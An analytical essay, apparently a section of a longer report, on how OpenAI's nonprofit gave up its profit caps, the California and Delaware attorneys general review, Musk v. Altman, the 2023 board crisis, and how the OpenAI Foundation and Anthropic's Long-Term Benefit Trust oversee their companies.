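OpenAI introduced the caps so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. The natural reading is that it could replace them with something else that served this purpose. A 26% stake doesn't give the public most of the money. OpenAI could reply that value also includes what people gain from using its products, which may far exceed its profits. But by that standard, a good supermarket chain also gives the public most of the value it creates, and OpenAI would never have needed a cap to keep its promise.

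A right to revise an arrangement doesn't make every revision fair. Suppose a landowner promises a village everything above $1 million from the sale of a field, to pay for a new school, and adds that the details may change. If building costs rise, the landowner can reasonably pay in installments or fund a smaller school. Giving most of the surplus to business partners because the field turned out to be worth more than anyone expected would be much harder to justify. It would be easier to justify if no sale could go ahead without those partners and they had refused to sign on the original terms. The village would then want to know what the partners had asked for and whether anyone had tried to offer them less.

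On the consent view, the revision was legitimate because Microsoft, the other investors and the nonprofit agreed to it, provided that the nonprofit's directors were free to refuse. Supporters of democratic authorization have to explain why removing the cap would wrong anyone if OpenAI had no standing to set it. One answer is that OpenAI may have had a duty not to reduce what the public was due, even if it lacked the standing to decide what that was. Similarly, someone who picks up a lost wallet can't share the money among friends, because they have no authority over it.

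On the trustee view, the directors could revise the promise if they had good reason to, got fair value and had no personal stake in the decision. Some evidence favors them: OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the board and that the board approved the terms unanimously, and it classes every director except Altman as independent. These are the usual safeguards when a charity sells something valuable, and critics sometimes underrate them.

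But outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI hasn't released the sum of the remaining caps or the number of shares under the warrant. Secrecy about the caps may once have helped it bargain with new investors, but publishing these figures seems unlikely to do harm now that nobody has a cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand the figures before they let the exchange go ahead, and the public had to trust them to judge whether the exchange was fair.

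## Whether approval by attorneys general and courts counts as public authorization

The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, were both elected by their states' voters. Their offices examined the plan for about a year, obtained roughly 20 concessions, and agreed in late October 2025 not to object. If anyone gave the public's permission to remove the cap, they probably did. A bill in California's legislature and a lawsuit by Elon Musk might also have led to a public decision, but neither did.

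### How the two states got involved

Jennings had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. Bonta had authority because California supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. If either thought the directors were giving away charitable property, they could go to court. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete in April 2025 that only Musk's lawsuit or action by one of the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's mission.

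OpenAI also faced deadlines from its investors for the restructuring, while California's attorney general had no deadline for deciding. "You can't hurry the attorneys general," Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Obsolete.

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of its nonprofit. In April, more than 50 organizations petitioned him to halt the conversion, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). They estimated that up to $300 billion in charitable assets was at stake. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response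 to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the new deal on October 10 and 13, 2025. OpenAI and California had signed an agreement by the time the company announced the recapitalization on October 28.

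### What OpenAI agreed to

The main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware obtained largely the same ones. Several concern safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

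Other terms protect the nonprofit's power over the company. Only the OpenAI Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. The two boards overlap heavily, so the memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety chair, who don't also serve on the company's board.

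OpenAI must also give California 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

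Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes several weaknesses in these terms. One is that shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That looks hard to achieve for now, but if new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the figure would fall to about 78%.

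The independence requirement is weaker than it sounds because the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that at least seven of the nonprofit's directors, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, and the company's compliance chief helps provide it. A September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published apparently sets out the safety committee's full powers.

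Almost every term the attorneys general secured in the memorandum improves on the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, which would have made the nonprofit an ordinary minority shareholder with no special control. But the terms don't restore the capped structure, under which the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes first only in safety and security decisions, a category that, as Not For Private Gain points out, doesn't explicitly cover activities such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds.

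### A bill that ended up about aircraft

California's legislature could have decided the matter itself. In February 2025, Assembly Member Diane Papan introduced AB 501, a bill that didn't name OpenAI but would have blocked its conversion. In April, a rewrite turned it into a bill about aircraft liens. Obsolete reported that the change came without explanation and that Papan's office hadn't replied to a request for comment.

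The lawmakers never voted on the original text, so they neither approved nor rejected the conversion, and nobody had to defend a position in public. A debate might have forced the conversion's supporters to explain why the nonprofit should give up its claim to returns above the caps.

Even if the bill had passed and blocked the conversion, it would only have kept the capped structure in place, with caps that OpenAI and its investors had negotiated and were raising by 20% a year. To authorize a division of AI's gains, the legislature would have had to consider what the division should be.

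### Musk v. Altman

Musk's case came closest to producing a court ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had used it to build a business worth $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

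Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he filed the federal suit in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least clear to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said the investment had removed the profit caps, but the agreement kept them and added the escalator.

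Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide before trial whether Musk had sued too late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had. They also rejected his claim against Microsoft for that reason. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, May 18, 2026, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

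OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", while Molo called the limitations defense "technical". Savitt has a point, because the jury decided a disputed question of fact about when Musk's claims arose. But as Molo said, it made no finding on whether anyone breached a charitable trust, and The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form. So no one can fairly cite the case as a court's approval of OpenAI's structure or as proof that Altman and Brockman stole a charity.

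Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances may be poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that losing plaintiffs can very rarely appeal this kind of verdict, because the deadline is usually a clear rule.

If Musk had sued in time and won, the court would have decided the important question of whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable property. It might also have returned a great deal of money to the nonprofit, since Musk had asked in April 2026 for any damages to go there, and his expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. But a judge enforcing a charity's purpose doesn't ask the public how to divide AI's profits. Nobody had appointed Musk to represent humanity either, and he owned a competing AI company, xAI.

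### The case that the public gave its permission

Erman and Furendal accept that elected governments can pass democratic authority on to other bodies. Bonta and Jennings have a more direct mandate, because voters elected them and they used powers that elected legislatures had created for supervising charities. Delaware law also makes its attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case those beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

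The attorneys general also changed the outcome. OpenAI's board had announced that it would give up control of the company, but it kept control after talks with them. Even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring conflicts with the charitable mission, calls the final version a substantial improvement on the first.

Some critics thought the main issue was control, and that people worried too much about whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. One former OpenAI employee asked Obsolete's readers to imagine a nonprofit that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and existed to make nuclear technology benefit humanity, and then asked what sum could justify selling that control. The attorneys general seem to have taken this worry seriously, since most of their conditions concern who makes decisions.

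Outsiders had some influence too. Unlike customers in a utility rate case, the petitioners couldn't question OpenAI's witnesses, but they could put objections to an official with the power to act on them, and OpenAI felt it had to reply. The agreement also continues after the deal, and neither side can end it alone. A San Francisco court will settle disputes about it. If OpenAI breaks its commitment on the safety committee, California can sue, whereas a member of the public who relied on OpenAI's 2019 blog post almost certainly couldn't.

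The case for treating the attorneys general's approval as public authorization is serious. Before 2025, OpenAI itself was humanity's only active representative in negotiations over the company's structure. In 2025, two state attorneys general took on that role, with their own advisers and no shares in the company.

### Limits of the review

That case is weakest on the money, because neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the profit caps or gives the size of the Foundation's stake. The memorandum's only clause on price states that Bonta relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

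The exchange could have been fair even if the division of AI's gains was not, because the escalator had already made the nonprofit's claim less valuable. Bonta and Jennings may have looked into this. Their offices saw documents that outsiders haven't seen, and Jennings says she wanted the nonprofit to be "treated fairly". But if they started from the nonprofit's claim as it stood in 2025, they accepted the terms OpenAI and its investors had agreed in 2019 and 2023, and checked one exchange without deciding how much of AI's gains the public should get.

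The memorandum also does not protect the Foundation's future share. None of the four changes that require 21 days' notice is about money, so the company could dilute the Foundation's stake by issuing new shares without notice, as long as the Foundation's voting rights and control of the company stayed the same. California's general rules for charities would still apply if the Foundation itself sold a large part of its property.

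Another problem is that the talks were private, unlike the British consultation on dividend caps. Opponents of OpenAI's deal could write to the attorneys general, and many did. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. But the public couldn't comment on the final terms before the parties signed them. OpenAI had better access, and the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reported that the decision followed "a heavy lobbying campaign".

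There were decent reasons to negotiate in private. OpenAI had commercial secrets to protect, and officials who may have to sue a company don't usually publish their strategy. Both reasons are weaker now that the deal has closed.

More than 60 California nonprofits had joined EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wanted a different remedy, the transfer of OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent organization. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the coalition's precedent, Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. It moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell, a member of the coalition, complained that the OpenAI deal let the same people sit on both boards, and saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

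The Blue Cross approach would probably have produced a more independent charity, but an outside foundation with no power over OpenAI couldn't have stopped it from releasing a dangerous model. Bonta and Jennings had to choose between independence and control, or mix the two. Reasonable people could disagree about that choice, which is a good argument for making it in public.

### Forty million people out of eight billion

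California and Delaware together have about 40 million residents, or half a percent of the world's population. A girl in Azerbaijan can't vote for either state's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, may represent the girl in law, but only Delaware's voters can remove Jennings from office if she does it badly.

The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California and its plans to hire more people there. OpenAI's first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. None of this is improper, because Californians elected Bonta to look after their interests. But humanity has no particular interest in where OpenAI has its offices, and a negotiator who asks for one thing may have to settle for less of another.

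This doesn't prove that Bonta traded away anything that mattered to foreigners. The safety terms protect people everywhere, since a dangerous model can harm people in any country. But the Foundation can't spend the same dollar in both California and Azerbaijan, and the memorandum says that the nonprofit's charitable assets in California "benefit the People of California". Officials who answer to Californians are least suited to speak for everyone else when the issue is how the Foundation spends its money.

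A child's guardian doesn't answer to the child, which supports the case for attorneys general as guardians of a charity. But when a child settles a lawsuit, an American court usually has to find that the terms are good for her before they bind her. Nobody made a comparable public finding on humanity's behalf.

### Not objecting and authorizing

Bonta agreed only that he "shall not object" to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, that nothing important changed, and that the nonprofit's own board approved the deal. He also reserved all his rights. Several news reports overstated this by saying that he had "approved" the restructuring or "signed off" on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) more accurately reported that both attorneys general had said they would not oppose the plan.

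The distinction can seem trivial, because an official who could have gone to court but instead bargained for a year and then promised not to interfere has plainly allowed the deal to happen. If the deal turns out badly, voters can reasonably blame the official for allowing it.

Still, allowing something and authorizing it are different. A fire inspector who lets a hotel open hasn't decided that the town needs a hotel or what a room should cost. Bonta and Jennings went further than most inspectors do, because they demanded changes to OpenAI's restructuring and regular meetings with the company. But OpenAI still proposed the deal and set the financial terms, and the attorneys general could insist only on what they might win in court or what the company would concede to avoid a fight. An official might think that 26% was too little for the public and still conclude that no judge would block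 the deal on that ground.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff also attacked the agreement, saying in Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". He is right that a promise not to object doesn't make an unlawful act lawful. For the same reason, he can't treat their decision as an endorsement of everything OpenAI did. By its own terms, the memorandum doesn't determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

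The approval was mainly a check on abuse. Two elected officials stopped the nonprofit's board from giving up control, had their own advisers look at the price, and obtained promises they can enforce. On the view that the board is a trustee for humanity, this is a substantial improvement, because such a trustee needs an outside enforcer and the board now has a better one than it had in 2019.

The agreement falls short of public consent. Voters in two states have some indirect responsibility for the terms on safety and control, because their representatives negotiated them. It is hard to say the same about the division of money, which the published terms barely discuss. The attorneys general didn't set the original caps, and the memorandum leaves the Foundation free to spend its wealth on anything that fits its charitable purpose. Someone who thinks dividing AI's gains requires democratic authorization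 should regard the deal as a legal safeguard on a private decision.

How well the safeguard works will depend on who holds these offices. *Not For Private Gain* expects the required meetings to make oversight more active, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. It also urges the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's account of its compliance. If the Foundation's directors stopped supervising the company, a future attorney general of California would have to notice and then be willing to sue one of the state's most valuable employers.

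## How nonprofit boards and trusts have performed in control of AI companies

An attorney general can sue directors who neglect a charity but can't supervise an AI company for them, so that job falls to the board. Under the trustee view, directors need a definite purpose, no personal stake, enough knowledge to decide well, a duty to report, and someone outside who can enforce their duties. OpenAI's directors formally met most of these requirements in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman but failed to keep him out.

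### Altman's dismissal and return

The four directors who decided to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. GeekWire reconstructed the next few days from court records. On Friday, November 17, the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Mira Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, had learned of the plan the night before. She called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

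Brockman and the head of research resigned that day, and many other employees told Altman they would follow. By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ them. It estimated that it would need roughly $25 billion to hire the whole team and match their pay and unvested equity. On Sunday, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues.

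Weiss writes that almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and that some investors considered writing off their holdings entirely. Within five days of dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### How Microsoft and Altman helped choose the new board

On the Tuesday, while Altman was negotiating his return, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor who had long sat on Amazon's board. Nadella later testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

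GeekWire called this something close to a "shadow veto", which may be a little strong, since Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought appointing him was "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. But he was judging candidates partly by whether they suited Microsoft, and it was odd to ask OpenAI's largest investor who should restrain investors. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem.

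Altman's role raises a more serious conflict of interest, because he helped to select the directors who would oversee an investigation into his dismissal. Someone accused of misleading a family's trustees wouldn't normally help to choose the people who look into it. Smith warned Altman that with Summers on the board, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and Altman said he could accept that.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

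Microsoft also pushed for and got an observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed it, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

### Whether the directors lacked power or used it badly

One explanation for the board's defeat is that its power was never real, because others had the informal leverage that Weiss describes. Investors usually hand over money in stages, so they can threaten to withhold the next payment. A technology company may supply computing power that is hard to replace. A famous chief executive can threaten to leave and take the staff along. OpenAI's board faced all three pressures in the same weekend.

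Weiss uses an example to show why even perfectly public-spirited directors might give in to an investor. A startup's product is almost ready, and adding a safety feature would raise its value to society by 10 units. The startup's investor doesn't care about society and threatens to cut off all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately. If the startup closes, the value to society is zero.

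| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the board would do if left alone | What it does under the threat | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors give in because a less safe product is still better than none. They aren't corrupt, and replacing them with more principled people would help only if the newcomers would rather close the company than compromise at all. Weiss thinks directors that rigid would also be bad for society.

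OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than the board in this example. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, their company might have collapsed, but the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, with the same staff and no charity in control. Directors who rated that outcome at −10 and Altman's leadership at −5 would have done better to reinstate him. Microsoft's offer made their threat to let the company fail much less useful.

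The offer also meant that staff could leave at little financial cost. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, so Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was more than $30 million each. The cap limited what they could earn, but they still had a great deal to lose if the company fell apart. Many may simply have thought Altman was a good chief executive. Loyalty and money both gave them reason to support him, so it is hard to tell which motivated them.

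The other explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and by Sunday they had replaced her with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. They didn't consult Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. They asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of their leader and gave only one vague sentence of explanation. Nadella called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and testified that he never got a more specific explanation. He isn't a neutral witness, but the board is hard to defend on this point. The directors may have had legal reasons for saying so little in public, but they could have foreseen that problem.

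The directors had also tolerated poor information for at least a year. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the board about this release. The episode fits both explanations, because managers who don't tell directors about a major product are treating them as unimportant, but directors who can fire the chief executive can also insist on a week's notice before a launch.

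If OpenAI's board had to reinstate Altman only because it made mistakes, more experienced directors could fix the problem. If it lacked leverage, OpenAI would need several suppliers of computing power, a reserve of cash and managers who could run the company without him. The evidence seems to partly support both explanations. A better-prepared board, with reasons it could share, might have kept enough of the staff to survive, but it couldn't have replaced Microsoft's data centers over a weekend.

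### Whether later reforms fixed the problem

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate AI companies. They had an interest in blaming the structure for a failure in which they took part, but they are also two of the very few people who have tried to use a nonprofit's power against the managers of a leading AI company.

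Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, by then directors, replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had rejected, in its review, the idea that safety concerns required replacing Altman. If that is right, the November 2023 dispute was about trust and management, and it is weaker evidence of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. It is still relevant to the trustee view, because a board needs to be able to remove a chief executive it doesn't trust, whatever the reason.

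OpenAI could also point to its reforms. It added three directors who had run or advised large organizations, and announced at the same time that Altman would rejoin the board. In May 2024, it created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of the committee's four leaders (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to supervise the safety of products he was also responsible for selling. The committee is now more independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon University professor who has no vote on the company's board.

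These changes probably made the board more competent, but it is less clear that they made it more willing to resist commercial pressure. In December 2024, this enlarged and more experienced board announced that the nonprofit would give up control of the business, and it reversed that plan only after talks with two attorneys general. Taylor and Summers's reply would be more convincing if the board had kept control without outside pressure.

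### Nine directors on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation has full formal power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but nine of its own 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government, attend the company's board only as non-voting observers, according to OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a company director, they would need at least four votes from people who serve on the company's board with that director.

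OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings should learn about new products before the public does, and two separate boards might argue over which had authority. But the overlap also means that nine people have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

Research on older companies suggests that this drawback is real. Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large businesses for generations, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Earlier studies had found that such companies were, on average, about as profitable as investor-owned companies. To find out why some did better than others, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied the performance of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 in *Managerial Distance and Virtual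 Ownership* (2013). They measured "managerial distance", the degree to which a foundation's board was set up to judge the company's managers objectively from outside. Greater distance was associated with better financial performance.

By that measure, OpenAI's arrangement looks poor, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But the study found only a correlation, and well-run foundations may do many other things right. It measured financial performance, so it can't show whether a foundation served the public. Still, it undermines the idea that a foundation must merge its board with the company's to get good results. It also shows that a nonprofit owner can sustain a business in competitive markets for a long time, though brewing beer requires much less outside capital than training AI models.

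The newest members of both boards are David Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation emphasizes their experience leading global institutions through technological change. They will presumably be useful as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public, but it is not obvious that either appointment helps the boards learn what humanity as a whole wants.

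### A charity with one enormous asset

The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Nearly all the money the Foundation can ever spend depends on this one company.

Someone managing money for others would normally spread it across many investments. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do this, because selling its shares quickly might depress their price and would shrink the stake it was promised. It has to supervise OpenAI while hoping the company's value rises. If the board delayed a product for safety reasons and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, some 340 times what it gave away in 2025.

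A director wouldn't personally lose the $14 billion, so this conflict is milder than an investor's. In some ways it is harder to notice, because the director can honestly think of the loss as medical research that will never happen. California's condition that directors ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions is therefore hard to check. The nonprofit had this conflict only above the caps under the old structure, but now every change in the share price affects the Foundation.

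The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a worry among nonprofit advocates that the Foundation could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. OpenAI says that tying the Foundation to the company lets the charity grow with the business. The worry and OpenAI's claim can both be right, and the Foundation depends on the company most when OpenAI does well.

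US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and the foundation and its insiders usually can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, a category with looser rules. If it were a private foundation, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year and would probably have to reduce its 26% stake. The stricter rules would increase its giving but could weaken its control of the company, so someone who cares mainly about control of AGI might be glad that it is exempt.

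### What the Foundation has done with its money

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, which is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the Foundation had owned its shares for only two months and couldn't easily turn them into cash. The main round of grants came ten years after OpenAI began as a charity, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called it OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then.

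The OpenAI Foundation's spending rose quickly in 2026. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its approvals, though not its payments, had reached the target ahead of schedule.

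The OpenAI Foundation is harder to hold to its $25 billion commitment because, as Fortune (2026) noted, it gave no time frame. At the recent rate of about $1.5 billion a year, the commitment would take nearly 17 years to fulfill. OpenAI argues that the 2025 exchange gave the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. That argument gets weaker the longer the money stays in OpenAI's shares, unless the board has a good reason to wait. It may have one, since few charities could spend billions well in their first year and the shares may be worth more later.

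In its first big round of grants, the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, all in the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The groups could spend the money on whatever they needed, which is generous by the standards of institutional philanthropy and avoids some of the paternalism that critics see in large donors. But funding only American groups was an unusual start for a charity devoted to all of humanity. The newer medical program could reach much further. It covers Alzheimer's disease, open health data and underfunded diseases that kill many people, and a cheap treatment for any of these diseases would also be useful outside the United States.

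For most of its life, OpenAI's nonprofit seems to have had little capacity of its own. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, GeekWire reported. His testimony is weak evidence that there were none, because he also said he knew of no grants by the nonprofit, which had announced $40.5 million of them five months earlier. But the OpenAI Foundation's own statements about its staff are consistent with his. It announced what it called its initial hires in March 2026, and in a later recruitment notice it described the team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs.

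The same notice describes the Foundation as operating independently of the company, but its early appointments suggest that independence will take time. Of the five senior people Taylor named in March, three had worked at OpenAI. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads a program that includes funding for independent testing of AI models. Zaremba knows the subject extremely well, but a tester who finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model would be reporting on a company he helped start. In November 2025, Altman signed the nonprofit's tax return for the previous year, OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), as its director, president and chief executive. Four months later, the board was still looking for an executive director.

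### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops Claude, separates supervision from ownership more clearly. It is a public benefit corporation that has never capped its investors' returns, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has special rights over it. The trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. They serve short terms and choose their own successors. Weiss explains that they could at first only block certain decisions, but that the design eventually gives them the power to elect a majority of the board.

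The trust meets the condition about personal stakes better than the OpenAI Foundation does. Its trustees don't run the company, and the trust doesn't hand out money, so it doesn't need Anthropic's share price to rise to fund its work. But this also means it can't do what a cap was supposed to do, because it has no claim on Anthropic's profits for the public, even if they reach a trillion dollars.

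Weiss quotes the trust's aim as developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which leaves the trustees as much room for interpretation as OpenAI's mission leaves its directors. The trustees may be less competent than OpenAI's directors, because they are outsiders with other jobs who have to choose directors for a company whose technology changes every few months, and they depend on that company for much of what they know. Weiss suggests that professional stewards could one day serve several AI startups at once and spread the cost of expertise among them.

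Enforcement is the weakest point of Anthropic's trust. According to the company's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust's power grows. The company called this a failsafe for an experiment. It is a sensible precaution against reckless or incompetent trustees, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to restrain abolish that restraint if enough of them agree. OpenAI's staff and investors had to threaten to walk out to overturn a board decision in 2023, whereas Anthropic's shareholders could do something similar through a legal procedure.

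The public has no equivalent power. John Morley and colleagues explained in a 2023 article that the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust. OpenAI's nonprofit at least answers to attorneys general, but Weiss cites the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who describe this kind of oversight as "often weak, with limited resources and infrequent regulatory actions".

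Weiss warns that two companies are too small a sample to show whether such structures work in general. The trust is especially hard to assess because it gained its main power in stages, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's strength becomes clear only in an open conflict with managers.

Both companies plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed its plan on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI announced a week later that it had filed confidential paperwork. OpenAI had not settled on a date and said "it may be a while", according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

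A stock market listing could help the boards and trusts that oversee AI companies. A company that can raise money from millions of investors relies less on any one of them, which would reduce the kind of leverage Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation could sell some of its shares more easily and depend less on a single asset. At Anthropic, the large majority needed to change the trust might become harder to assemble if many small investors held the stock and didn't vote.

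A public listing could also make supervision harder. The cost of every cautious decision would show in the share price within minutes, and employees with shares they could sell would be watching it. If a few large funds bought most of the stock, they might agree to weaken the trust more easily than Anthropic's early backers would have, because the funds never chose to back an experiment in governance.

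A stock market listing would let many more investors sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to weigh the public benefit, but people who own no stock still could not. Delaware law requires shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.
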